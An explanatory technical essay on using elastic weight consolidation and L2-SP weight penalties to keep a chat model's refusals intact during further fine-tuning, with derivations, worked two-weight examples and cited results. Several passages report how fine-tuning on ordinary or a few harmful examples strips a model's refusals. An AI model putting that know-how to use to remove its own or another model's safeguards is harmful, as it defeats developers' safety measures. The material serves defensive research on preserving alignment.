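# Elastic weight consolidation and L2-SP as anchors for aligned model behavior

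## Why further training erodes aligned behavior, and what a weight penalty does

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and L2-SP are two methods for training a neural network on something new while preserving its existing behavior. Each adds a penalty to the training objective that grows as the network's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, move away from a saved earlier copy. L2-SP penalizes changes to all weights equally, while EWC penalizes changes more for weights that matter more to the earlier behavior. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced EWC with experiments on handwritten digits and Atari games. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, 2018) recommended L2-SP (SP for "starting point") as the standard baseline for adapting image classifiers.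 The same penalties might help a chat model keep answering ordinary requests and refusing harmful ones while someone trains it for a new job.

### How a model learns to help and to refuse

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The loss measures how badly these probabilities fit the training text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, summed or averaged over the examples. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Training repeatedly moves all the weights a small step against the gradient, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. Fine-tuning starts from the weights of an existing model and applies the same procedure to a smaller, more specific dataset.

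A language model pretrained on a large body of text only continues the text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic way to turn it into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune the model on questions paired with good answers. They then collect human judgments of which of several answers is better and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to give answers the reward model rates highly. A later method, direct preference optimization, trains directly on the pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model.

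Developers can train a model to refuse at any of these stages. The simplest way is to mix harmful prompts paired with refusals into the fine-tuning data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which making these pairs about 5% of the data was often enough to produce safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts. The aligned checkpoint, θ⁰, is the model's saved weights after all these stages, and θᵢ⁰ is its i-th weight.

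### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first showed, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, that fine-tuning can undo alignment even when nobody intends it to. They wrote a test of 330 harmful instructions, had GPT-4 score each reply from 1 to 5, and measured the share of replies that received the worst score. One pass over Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, raised that share from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Fine-tuning on ten deliberately harmful examples raised it much more for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 1.8% to 88.8%.

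Further training erodes aligned behavior in newer models too. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed much less, falling from 68.6% to 55.0%. They tested only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to the largest models.

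How much safety a model loses in further training depends considerably on the training settings. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) cut the rate of unsafe answers after harmless fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat from about 16% to about 5%, mainly by making smaller and steadier updates to the weights. One harmless dataset they tried, ORCA, caused almost no loss of safety. A weight penalty therefore has to beat carefully tuned plain fine-tuning, since comparing it with fine-tuning at too high a learning rate overstates its benefit.

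Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities through new training. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani et al., 2025) treats safety training as the first task and the user's fine-tuning as the second, and the model forgets the first while learning the second. The basic cause is that the fine-tuning data contains no harmful requests, so a step that improves the new answers lowers the loss even if it ruins the model's refusals.

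It is unclear why such steps should be common. Safety seems to depend strongly on only a few directions in weight space, and with billions of weights, an unrelated update should almost always miss them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that updates miss these directions only at first. The new task's loss surface is curved, so the gradient turns as the weights move, and it can turn toward the sensitive directions. They prove that when the curvature couples the gradient to those directions in this way, the damage early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. The proof assumes this coupling, and whether a given dataset has it must be tested empirically.

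"Forgetting" may also be too strong a word for what happens. After the 100-example fine-tuning, Guo and colleagues brought harmful answers back to 0% with only 10 safety examples. Their internal measurements showed that the network still had a refusal signal, with a stronger signal toward compliance on top of it. Much of what the model needs in order to refuse apparently survives. This is mildly encouraging for methods that try to hold the weights near θ⁰, since there may not be much to protect.

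### Two penalties in one notation

Qi and colleagues mentioned regularized fine-tuning, with the EWC paper as an example, among the remedies they had not tested. The general recipe is to minimize

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \text{penalty for leaving } \theta^0,$$

where L_new is the ordinary loss on the new data. The two penalties are:

$$\text{L2-SP:}\quad \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_i \left(\theta_i-\theta_i^0\right)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{EWC:}\quad \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\left(\theta_i-\theta_i^0\right)^2$$

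The coefficients α and λ set how much the penalty counts against the new loss. Fᵢ is the estimated Fisher information of weight i, which measures how much the model's output probabilities change when that weight changes slightly. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value. The pull on weight i is α(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰) under L2-SP and λFᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰) under EWC, so both grow in proportion to the weight's distance from its old value. The springs are equally stiff in L2-SP, but in EWC they are stiffer for weights with larger Fᵢ. If every Fᵢ were 1, the two formulas would have the same form.

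Weight decay, which is standard in training, has the same form as L2-SP with zero in place of θ⁰. It therefore pulls the weights toward zero and away from the aligned checkpoint.

A toy case with two weights shows what the Fisher numbers can buy. Suppose the new task would like each weight to move by 1, and its loss for a weight that has moved by d is ½(1 − d)². The old behavior depends heavily on the first weight (F = 9) and hardly at all on the second (F = 0.1). For small moves, the damage to the old behavior is about ½F d² per weight, if the weights do not interact. With α = 1 and λ = 0.27, the two penalties end at the same new-task loss:

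| Penalty | Move of the important weight | Move of the unimportant weight | New-task loss | Damage to old behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-SP, α = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.14 |
| EWC, λ = 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

EWC does less than half the damage for the same amount of learning, because most of the change is in the unimportant weight. But the example favors EWC by assuming that the Fisher values are exact and that the weights act independently, neither of which is guaranteed in a real language model. L2-SP needs only the saved checkpoint, while EWC also needs examples of the behavior worth protecting to estimate how important each weight is.

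### Anchoring outputs, replaying data, restricting the update

Weights matter only through their effect on the model's outputs, so another option is to penalize changes in the outputs. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which for two probability distributions P and Q is the average of log(P/Q) over samples drawn from P. It is zero when the two are the same and grows as they differ more, and swapping P and Q generally changes the value. Developers already penalize this divergence in reinforcement learning from human feedback to keep the model close to its starting point.

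The KL divergence may also be a useful measure of forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the divergence between the fine-tuned and original models, measured on the new task alone, predicts how much the model forgets; Lambert gives the fit as R² = 0.96. In different experiments, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52, or an R² of about 0.27. Output drift is clearly related to forgetting, but a small drift on the new task doesn't guarantee that refusals are intact.

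Springer and colleagues show that, for a model that fits its alignment data perfectly, the loss of alignment equals the KL divergence from the aligned checkpoint on that data. They also show that, for small weight changes, a quadratic formula built from the Fisher information approximates this divergence. EWC's penalty is a simplified version of that formula, so it approximates an output penalty on the old data while using less compute. The approximation becomes less accurate as the weights move farther from the checkpoint.

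Replay mixes stored examples of the old behavior into the new training data. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca data raised its harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. When Qi and colleagues added 500 safety examples, it still rose to 19.7%. Replay requires suitable data, which the person fine-tuning the model may not have. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, avoided this problem by having the model generate its own replay text. A KL penalty on that text nearly eliminated the loss of general abilities, but they did not measure refusals.

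Many of the experiments also use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and learns a small change to them. The change to each weight matrix is the product of two narrow matrices (it is "low-rank"), so there are far fewer numbers to train. This limits the form of the change, but nothing in the method refers to the old behavior, so LoRA training can still erode safety. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 2.4% of harmful requests after LoRA training on 100 Alpaca examples and 44.8% after 5,000. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports substantial safety losses from LoRA training on grade-school math problems. In one of Marek and colleagues' tests, on a small model that they trained further on mathematical text, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more.

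### What researchers measure, and what they trade

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. It depends on how replies are judged unsafe. Kim and colleagues use two methods. One looks for stock refusal phrases and counts any reply without them as unsafe, which would include gibberish. The other asks GPT-4 for a score from 1 to 5 and counts only a 5 as unsafe. Different papers also use different sets of requests, so an ASR of 10% in one need not match 10% in another. The change in ASR within a single experiment is more informative than its absolute level.

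A useless model can easily have a low ASR. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) fine-tuned six models on only harmful prompts and refusals. The resulting models refused 93–100% of harmful prompts, but also between 18.6% and 99.2% of harmless ones. A second measure is therefore over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses because they look harmful. Tests such as XSTest and OR-Bench consist of harmless requests that look harmful.

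The third measure is performance on the new task, because a model that has learned nothing will also keep its refusals. Alssum and colleagues, for instance, score their models on solving math problems, judging the sentiment of film reviews and writing Python programs.

A weight penalty trades these measures against one another. At zero strength, training is plain fine-tuning; at a very high strength, the model stays at the aligned checkpoint and the new data has no effect. Researchers call this the stability–plasticity trade-off. In the original EWC experiments, an equal penalty on every weight protected the first task fairly well but left the network unable to learn the second properly. EWC did much better, but in a replication with the same title as the original paper, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) found that it slightly impaired learning on new tasks.

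Marek and colleagues dispute that the trade-off is inevitable. In their experiments, a small model with spare capacity improved its Spanish without losing its English, as long as the loss penalized changes to its outputs on old text. Only a model trained close to saturation had to give up one for the other. A penalty on weight distance can also block changes that would help the new task without harming refusals, because many different weight settings produce the same behavior. How often that happens depends on how well the penalty distinguishes harmless changes from damaging ones, and L2-SP does not distinguish them.

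## The equal pull toward the starting weights: L2-SP

The L2-SP penalty, (α/2)Σ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)², pulls each weight back toward the aligned checkpoint with force α(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰). With learning rate η, a step of gradient descent is therefore

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{new}}}{\partial\theta_i} - \eta\alpha\left(\theta_i-\theta_i^0\right)$$

The first subtraction is ordinary fine-tuning. The second moves the weight back toward the checkpoint by a fraction ηα of the distance it has traveled. Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, describe the result as an interpolation: if ηα were 1, every step would end back at θ⁰, and if it were 0, the step would be plain fine-tuning. Real values are usually close to 0. With η = 0.00001 and α = 0.01, each step undoes one ten-millionth of the distance, which is negligible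 over a few thousand steps. (Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales each weight's step and so complicates the picture.)

Over a long run, the penalty does limit how far the weights can drift. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) prove an upper bound on the distance from the starting weights after training for time t, assuming a squared-error loss and a reasonably smooth model. The bound grows in proportion to t without a penalty, but with one it is proportional to (1 − e^(−αt))/α, which never exceeds 1/α.

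According to Li and colleagues, L2-SP adds less than 1% to the arithmetic in each training step for ResNet-101, an image classifier. For a language model, the larger burden is memory, because training has to keep a second copy of the weights. A copy of 8 billion weights stored as 16-bit numbers takes 16 gigabytes.

### Why weight decay is different

Ordinary weight decay pulls each weight toward zero instead of toward its starting value θᵢ⁰, so its pull on a weight is αθᵢ. At the first step of fine-tuning, L2-SP exerts no pull because every weight is still at its checkpoint value, whereas weight decay already pulls on the weights, most strongly on the largest ones.

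If a weight starts at 2 and has no effect on the new task, L2-SP leaves it at 2, while weight decay shrinks it a little at every step. If refusals depend on that weight, they weaken without any benefit to the new task. Li and colleagues considered the standard practice inconsistent because developers start from trained weights that they consider valuable, then add a penalty that pulls the model away from them.

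How much this matters depends on the learning rate and the length of the training run. Li and colleagues trained for 9,000 steps with initial learning rates of 0.005 to 0.02, so weight decay had plenty of time to take effect. In a short run at a learning rate of 0.00001, weight decay does little damage, and replacing it with an equally weak L2-SP penalty brings little benefit.

A newly added layer has no pretrained values for L2-SP to pull it toward. Li and colleagues had to replace the last layer of their classifiers for each new task, so they applied ordinary weight decay to that layer. Fine-tuning a chat model usually leaves its architecture unchanged, so θ⁰ includes a starting value for every weight.

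### Where the penalty came from

Statisticians were shrinking estimates toward chosen values long before deep learning. Chelba and Acero (2006), in *Adaptation of maximum entropy capitalizer*, applied the idea to a program that restores capital letters to lowercase text. They first trained it on 20 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, then adapted it to broadcast news with 25,000 to 70,000 words of transcripts. For the adaptation, they gave each weight a Gaussian prior centered on its old value, with variance σ². The negative logarithm of this prior is (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. The first term is the L2-SP penalty with α = 1/σ², so a smaller variance means a stronger pull toward the old value.

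Adapting the program to ABC transcripts cut its error rate on them from 1.8% to 1.4%, but adapting it to CNN transcripts instead raised its error rate on ABC to 2.4%. The researchers had chosen the variance, which sets the strength of the pull, for accuracy on the adaptation data, and that strength did not prevent losses on other data.

In *Regularization techniques for fine-tuning in neural machine translation*, Miceli Barone, Haddow and colleagues (2017) applied the penalty to neural translation, crediting Chelba and Acero. They wanted to limit overfitting when adapting general translation systems to a small dataset of TED talks. The penalty alone slightly raised scores on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, from 31.20 to 31.25 for English–German and from 18.67 to 18.91 for English–Russian. Only the English–Russian gain was statistically significant.

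Li and colleagues named the penalty L2-SP a year later. They checked how much performance on the old task remained, but their main aim, like that of the earlier work, was better performance on the new one. Someone who wants to preserve refusals may need a much stronger pull toward the starting weights than these researchers would have chosen.

### How far the weights move in each direction

An appendix by Li and colleagues works out where training with L2-SP ends up, under what they call highly simplifying assumptions. Let θ* be the weights that minimize the new loss without any penalty. Near θ*, approximate the loss by a quadratic bowl:

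$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) \approx L_{\text{new}}(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H(\theta-\theta^*)$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how steeply the bowl curves. At the minimum of the penalized loss, the two gradients cancel:

$$H(\theta-\theta^*) + \alpha(\theta-\theta^0) = 0$$

This equation couples all the weights together. It separates if one measures movement along the eigenvectors of H, which are perpendicular directions in weight space, each with its own curvature h. Along each direction the solution is

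$$\theta = \frac{h}{h+\alpha}\,\theta^* + \frac{\alpha}{h+\alpha}\,\theta^0$$

The two fractions add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average of the new optimum and the starting point. The weights go nearly all the way to the new optimum where h is much larger than α, and stay near the starting point where h is much smaller.

Suppose there are only two directions, a steep one with h = 4 and a flat one with h = 0.25, and the new optimum lies at distance 1 along each. The new-task loss then starts 2.13 above its minimum. Suppose also that refusals depend on only one of the directions, with a Fisher value of 10, so moving a distance d along it does about ½ · 10 · d² of damage.

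| α | Move along steep direction | Move along flat direction | New-task loss remaining | Damage if refusals depend on the steep direction | Damage if they depend on the flat direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.40 | 0.2 | 0.001 |

With α = 1, the model still gets 92% of the available improvement on the new task. The penalty prevents 96% of the damage if refusals depend on the flat direction, but only 36% if they depend on the steep direction. Reducing the damage to 0.2 in the steep case requires α = 16, and the model then gets only 34% of the improvement.

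The curvature in this analysis comes entirely from the new task. The formula doesn't include which weights produce refusals, so L2-SP preserves refusals with little loss in new-task performance only when they happen to depend on directions that matter little to the new task.

The evidence on whether they do is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that reducing the conflict between safety and the gradients of fine-tuning examples made the loss of refusals less severe but did not prevent it. They conclude that generic drift from harmless fine-tuning is enough to cause substantial damage. If much of that drift contributes little to the new task, an equal pull could remove it with little harm to performance on the task. But *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for repairing fine-tuned models, is based on the view that safety occupies a small subspace of the weights that broad task gradients overwrite.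 It also cites a finding that updates for safety and for capability are not linearly separable. At least some of the refusal behavior would then lie in the steep directions.

An experiment by Tian and colleagues suggests that distance from the starting weights is, on its own, a poor guide to a fine-tuned model's accuracy. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, to classify clip art, and also tested it on photographs, sketches, paintings and quick drawings. Raising the L2-SP strength from 0 to 0.001 cut the distance from 0.59 to 0.34. Accuracy on clip art fell from 79.9% to 78.9%, and accuracy on the other styles stayed at about 41%. Their variant of L2-SP pulls a layer back only when its next gradient step would undo its progress so far. At a similar distance, 0.31, it reached 81.2% on clip art and 45.7% on the other styles. Which weights moved evidently mattered more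 than how far they moved in total, though robustness to new image styles differs from continuing to refuse harmful requests.

### Stopping early does much the same thing

Plain fine-tuning also moves slowly along flat directions, because the gradient there is small. In the quadratic model, gradient descent with very small steps covers a fraction 1 − e^(−ht) of the way to the new optimum in time t. At t = 1, this fraction is 0.98 for the steep direction above and 0.22 for the flat one. L2-SP with α = 1 gave 0.80 and 0.20.

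For linear models in general, early stopping resembles an L2 penalty. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) proves that stopping at time t gives an estimation error at most 1.69 times that of an L2 penalty of strength 1/t. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) notes that the correspondence also holds when training starts from a nonzero point and the penalty is centered on that point, as in L2-SP.

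A short, gentle fine-tuning run thus already acts somewhat like L2-SP, and training less may provide part of any benefit from the penalty. But the explicit penalty still pulls the weights toward their starting values when the new task needs a long run. Li and colleagues found it useful on top of early stopping, at least for image classifiers.

### L2-SP when training with LoRA

With LoRA, each merged weight matrix is W = W⁰ + AB, where W⁰ is the frozen original and A and B are the trained factors. If W⁰ comes from the aligned checkpoint, the distance from that checkpoint is just the size of AB. L2-SP on the merged weights becomes

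$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert W-W^0\rVert_F^2 = \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert AB\rVert_F^2$$

where the squared Frobenius norm, written with the subscript F, is the sum of the squared entries. There is no need for a second copy of the checkpoint. Khodak, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2021), in *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers*, studied a penalty of this form, which they named Frobenius decay, for networks built from products of matrices.

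Ordinary weight decay in LoRA training instead penalizes the two factors separately, by (γ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) in the Frobenius norm, where γ is the decay coefficient. Shrinking A and B toward zero also shrinks AB toward zero, so weight decay here pulls the model toward the aligned checkpoint. Tian and colleagues say that L2-SP reduces to ordinary weight decay under LoRA. The two penalties do pull toward the same weights, but they are different functions of A and B.

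The difference shows in the singular values of AB, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input along each of its main directions. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of their squares. The nuclear norm, written with a star, is their plain sum. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) gives a short derivation linking the nuclear norm to the factors:

$$\lVert AB\rVert_* \;\le\; \lVert A\rVert_F\,\lVert B\rVert_F \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert A\rVert_F^2+\lVert B\rVert_F^2\right)$$

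The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because the product of two numbers is at most the average of their squares. The weight decay penalty on the factors is therefore at least γ times the nuclear norm of the change.

The penalty can be much higher if the factors are unbalanced. If A and B are single numbers, 10 and 0.1, their product is 1 and the sum on the right is about 50. With A = B = 1, the product is the same but the sum is 1. Training can lower the penalty by rebalancing the factors, without changing the model, until the bound is tight. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails* (Kim, Kim and Ryu, 2025) therefore treats LoRA with weight decay as equivalent to minimizing the loss plus γ‖AB‖\*, with a limit on the rank of AB. Khodak and colleagues measured both sides of the bound while training a small factorized image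 network and found it tight throughout.

L2-SP pulls on a singular value s with force αs, so it resists large changes more than small ones, while the nuclear norm pulls on every nonzero singular value with the same force γ. If the steep and flat directions from the earlier example were two singular directions of AB, the moves would be 0.80 and 0.20 under L2-SP with α = 1, and 0.75 and 0 under the nuclear norm with γ = 1. The nuclear norm removes small changes completely and concentrates the rest in a few directions. In a sentiment classification test by Kim, Kim and Ryu, the rank of the best weight change fell from 749 without the penalty to 107 at a strength of 0.001 and 3 at 0.01. *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025) reports a similar concentration when applying LoRA to GPT-2, an early language model, with increasing weight decay. The effect on refusals depends on whether the surviving directions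 are ones that refusals need.

At common settings, ordinary LoRA training with weight decay already pulls weakly toward the aligned model. With a learning rate of 0.0002 and γ = 0.01, decay alone would shrink each factor by 0.2% over 1,000 steps, and their product by about 0.4%. *Stable-LoRA* (2026) attributes the slowness of weight decay to its being multiplied by the learning rate. An experiment that adds L2-SP therefore tests a stronger pull of a somewhat different shape.

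There seems to be room for a stronger pull. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used LoRA on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, and pulled the LoRA factors toward their starting values, except where the pull would work against progress on the new loss. On CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, a strength of 10 cut the distance traveled from 0.96 to 0.35 and left accuracy at about 80%. At a strength of 50, the distance fell to 0.28 and accuracy to 74.6%. These are small classification tasks, and the results concern only the new task. They show that a model can still learn a new task under a strong pull, but not that the pull preserves earlier behavior.

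In one case, weight decay under LoRA pulls away from the aligned checkpoint, as it does in full fine-tuning. This happens when a developer did the safety training with LoRA and someone continues training the same A and B. The frozen W⁰ is then the model from before safety training, and weight decay pulls toward that model. To anchor training at the aligned model, they can merge the safety update into the frozen weights and start a new pair of factors, or penalize the distance from the old product AB.

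## The importance-weighted pull: EWC and online EWC

L2-SP pulls on every weight equally, while EWC scales the pull on each weight by its Fisher value Fᵢ, using the penalty (λ/2)ΣFᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)². *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) gives two motivations for this penalty. One comes from Bayesian statistics and treats the old weights as a summary of the old data. The other starts from how much the model's outputs change when its weights change. The two motivations make different assumptions, and an aligned checkpoint satisfies one set better than the other.

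### The old posterior as the new prior

Bayesian statistics assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights. The prior is this distribution before seeing some data, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. Call the alignment data D_old and the fine-tuning data D_new. If the two are independent once the weights are given, Bayes' rule says

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}}, D_{\text{new}}) = \log p(D_{\text{new}} \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}}) + \text{constant}$$

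The first term on the right is the new loss with its sign reversed. The second is the posterior after alignment training, which now serves as the prior for fine-tuning. Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that it must contain everything the old data implies about the weights. With the exact posterior, training on the two datasets in sequence would give the same answer as training on both together, and the network would forget nothing. Nobody can compute that posterior for a large network, so EWC approximates it. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out the steps:

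1. Assume that θ⁰ is a local minimum of −log p(θ | D_old). The slope is zero there, so close to θ⁰ the function is roughly ½(θ − θ⁰)ᵀH(θ − θ⁰) plus a constant, where H is its Hessian. This amounts to replacing the posterior with a Gaussian centered on θ⁰, which is known as the Laplace approximation.
2. Assume that the model predicts the old data almost perfectly. H is then approximately N·F, where N is the number of old examples and F is the Fisher information matrix. (EWC ignores the prior that held before alignment training.)
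3. Keep only the diagonal of F, so that each weight has one number, Fᵢ.
4. Replace N with a strength λ that the user can choose.

The EWC penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior that gives weight i its own variance, 1/(λFᵢ), whereas Chelba and Acero's prior for their capitalization program gave every weight the same variance. If the old data determines a weight precisely, its Gaussian is narrow and the penalty pulls it strongly toward its old value.

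In principle, the derivation also determines λ. If L_new is an average over M new examples, dividing the objective by M gives λ = N/M, which is 0.1 for 1,000 alignment examples and 10,000 new ones. Kirkpatrick and colleagues instead chose λ by search and used 400 for Atari games.

### Keeping the outputs the same

The other derivation doesn't mention a posterior. It takes a set of prompts x and asks how far the output distribution moves when the weights change from θ⁰ to θ⁰ + δ. Measured by the KL divergence, with answers y drawn from the aligned model, the distance is

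$$D(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta^0}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log p_{\theta^0}(y\mid x) - \log p_{\theta^0+\delta}(y\mid x)\right]$$

Write g for the gradient of log p_θ(y | x) at θ⁰, and expand the second logarithm for small δ. The first-order term is −E[g]ᵀδ. It vanishes, because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1 whatever the weights are:

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = \sum_y p\,\nabla\log p = \sum_y \nabla p = \nabla 1 = 0$$

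The second-order term is −½δᵀE[∇² log p]δ. Differentiating log p twice gives ∇²p/p − ggᵀ, and the average of ∇²p/p is zero for the same reason as before. What remains is

$$D(\delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\left[g\,g^\top\right]$$

The i-th diagonal entry of F is the average squared gradient for weight i, and dropping the off-diagonal entries gives the EWC penalty with λ = 1. The penalty covers only the model's answers to the prompts used to compute F. How closely it tracks the divergence depends on how one estimates F and how much the dropped entries matter.

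The accuracy of the quadratic approximation ½F(θ − θ⁰)² also depends on how far the weights move. For example, a model with a single weight θ might refuse a certain request with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which gives a Fisher information F of p(1 − p). At θ⁰ = 2, the model refuses 88% of the time and F is 0.105. If fine-tuning lowers θ by 0.5, refusals drop to 82%, and the approximation gives 0.0131 when the true KL divergence is 0.0149. If fine-tuning lowers θ by 4, refusals drop to 12%, and the approximation gives 0.84 when the true value is 1.52.

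The error is much larger when the model starts out nearly certain to refuse. At θ⁰ = 6 it refuses 99.8% of the time and F is only 0.0025. Falling to 12% produces a divergence of 2.10, while the formula gives 0.08. A near-certain refusal can get a very low Fisher value because small changes to the weight hardly affect its probability.

In *Progress & Compress*, Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018) worried about the opposite effect in reinforcement learning agents, whose policies assign probabilities to actions. They argued that small weight changes cause larger KL changes in a more deterministic policy, so EWC would protect such policies more than others. To protect every task equally, they rescaled each task's Fisher matrix to a common size. Which effect dominates in a chat model's refusals depends on how strongly the weights affect the scores that determine the probabilities, a factor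 the one-weight model leaves out.

### Does an aligned checkpoint meet the assumptions?

| Assumption | Bayesian derivation | Output derivation | Aligned checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ⁰ is a minimum of the loss on the old data | Required | Not required | Doubtful after reinforcement learning |
| The model predicts the old data almost perfectly | Required | Not required | False for most text, closer for stock refusals |
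| The examples represent the old behavior | Required | Required, but prompts are enough | Depends on who does the fine-tuning |
| The weights stay near θ⁰ | Required | Required | Depends on the new data and on λ |
| Interactions between weights are negligible | Required for the diagonal | Required for the diagonal | Unlikely to hold exactly |

The first row is the most serious problem for the Bayesian account. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes a loss on a fixed dataset, but after reinforcement learning there is no fixed set of answers whose likelihood θ⁰ maximizes. Developers also generally stop training before any of the losses reaches a minimum.

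If θ⁰ is not a minimum, the old loss has some slope sᵢ along weight i, and moving the weight by δᵢ adds sᵢδᵢ to the loss, a term EWC leaves out. Suppose a weight has a Fisher value of 0.1 and a slope of 0.1. Moving it by 0.5 in the harmful direction raises the old loss by 0.05 through the slope and by only 0.0125 through the curvature, so EWC accounts for a fifth of the increase. The omission is worst for weights with low Fisher values, which are the ones EWC allows to move furthest.

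The output derivation avoids this difficulty. The KL divergence from θ⁰ is smallest at θ⁰ by definition, however the developer trained the model. Schwarz and colleagues make a similar point about reinforcement learning, where the EWC penalty protects the policy regardless of how the task assigned rewards. This is the better justification for a chat model. It is also practical, because someone without the original alignment data can write prompts, sample the aligned model's answers and compute F from those.

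A penalty that preserves the model's behavior also preserves its mistakes. The model in Guo and colleagues' test already answered a few harmful requests before any fine-tuning, and an ideal output penalty would preserve those answers along with its refusals. The choice of prompts also matters, because a Fisher estimate made only from harmful requests contains no direct information about how the model answers ordinary ones. Over-refusal could therefore rise without increasing the penalty much.

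Staying near θ⁰ is useful only if good weights for the new task exist nearby. Kirkpatrick and colleagues think this is likely in large networks, because many settings of the weights perform equally well. But Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) write in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* that EWC implicitly assumes the tasks share an optimum and struggles when they do not. Solving math problems and refusing to help with weapons involve different prompts, so a shared solution seems plausible. Fine-tuning on data full of harmful answers trains the model to do the opposite of its old behavior on similar prompts, and no setting of the weights can satisfy both objectives.

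### A worked example with two weights

The earlier two-weight comparison assumed exact Fisher values. To see what happens when they are wrong, put the aligned checkpoint at (0, 0) and let the new loss be

$$L_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_2-1)^2$$

Fine-tuning alone would end at (1, 1). The Fisher values are 10 and 0.1, so the old loss rises by ½(10θ₁² + 0.1θ₂²). At the minimum of the penalized loss, the two pulls on each weight cancel:

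$$(\theta_i-1) + \lambda F_i\theta_i = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta_i = \frac{1}{1+\lambda F_i}$$

With λ = 1, the weights end at 1/11 = 0.091 and 1/1.1 = 0.909. The new loss is ½(0.909² + 0.091²) = 0.417, and the old loss rises by ½(10 · 0.091² + 0.1 · 0.909²) = 0.083. L2-SP reaches the same new loss when α = 1.825, which moves both weights by 0.354 and raises the old loss by 0.633, over seven times as much as EWC does.

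The remaining rows of the table use wrong Fisher values to set the penalty. The damage is still computed with the true ones.

| Method | Final weights | New loss | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (1, 1) | 0 | 5.05 |
| L2-SP, α = 1.825 | (0.354, 0.354) | 0.417 | 0.633 |
| EWC with the true values (10, 0.1), λ = 1 | (0.091, 0.909) | 0.417 | 0.083 |
| EWC with the values swapped (0.1, 10), λ = 1 | (0.909, 0.091) | 0.417 | 4.13 |
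| EWC with rough values (2, 1), λ = 1.29 | (0.280, 0.438) | 0.417 | 0.40 |

A wrong Fisher estimate can be worse than none. If an estimation error swaps the two values, EWC holds the unimportant weight in place and lets the important one move. The old loss then rises by 4.13, more than six times as much as under L2-SP. Plain fine-tuning would also have done better if stopped early, since here it passes through (0.354, 0.354), the point where L2-SP ends.

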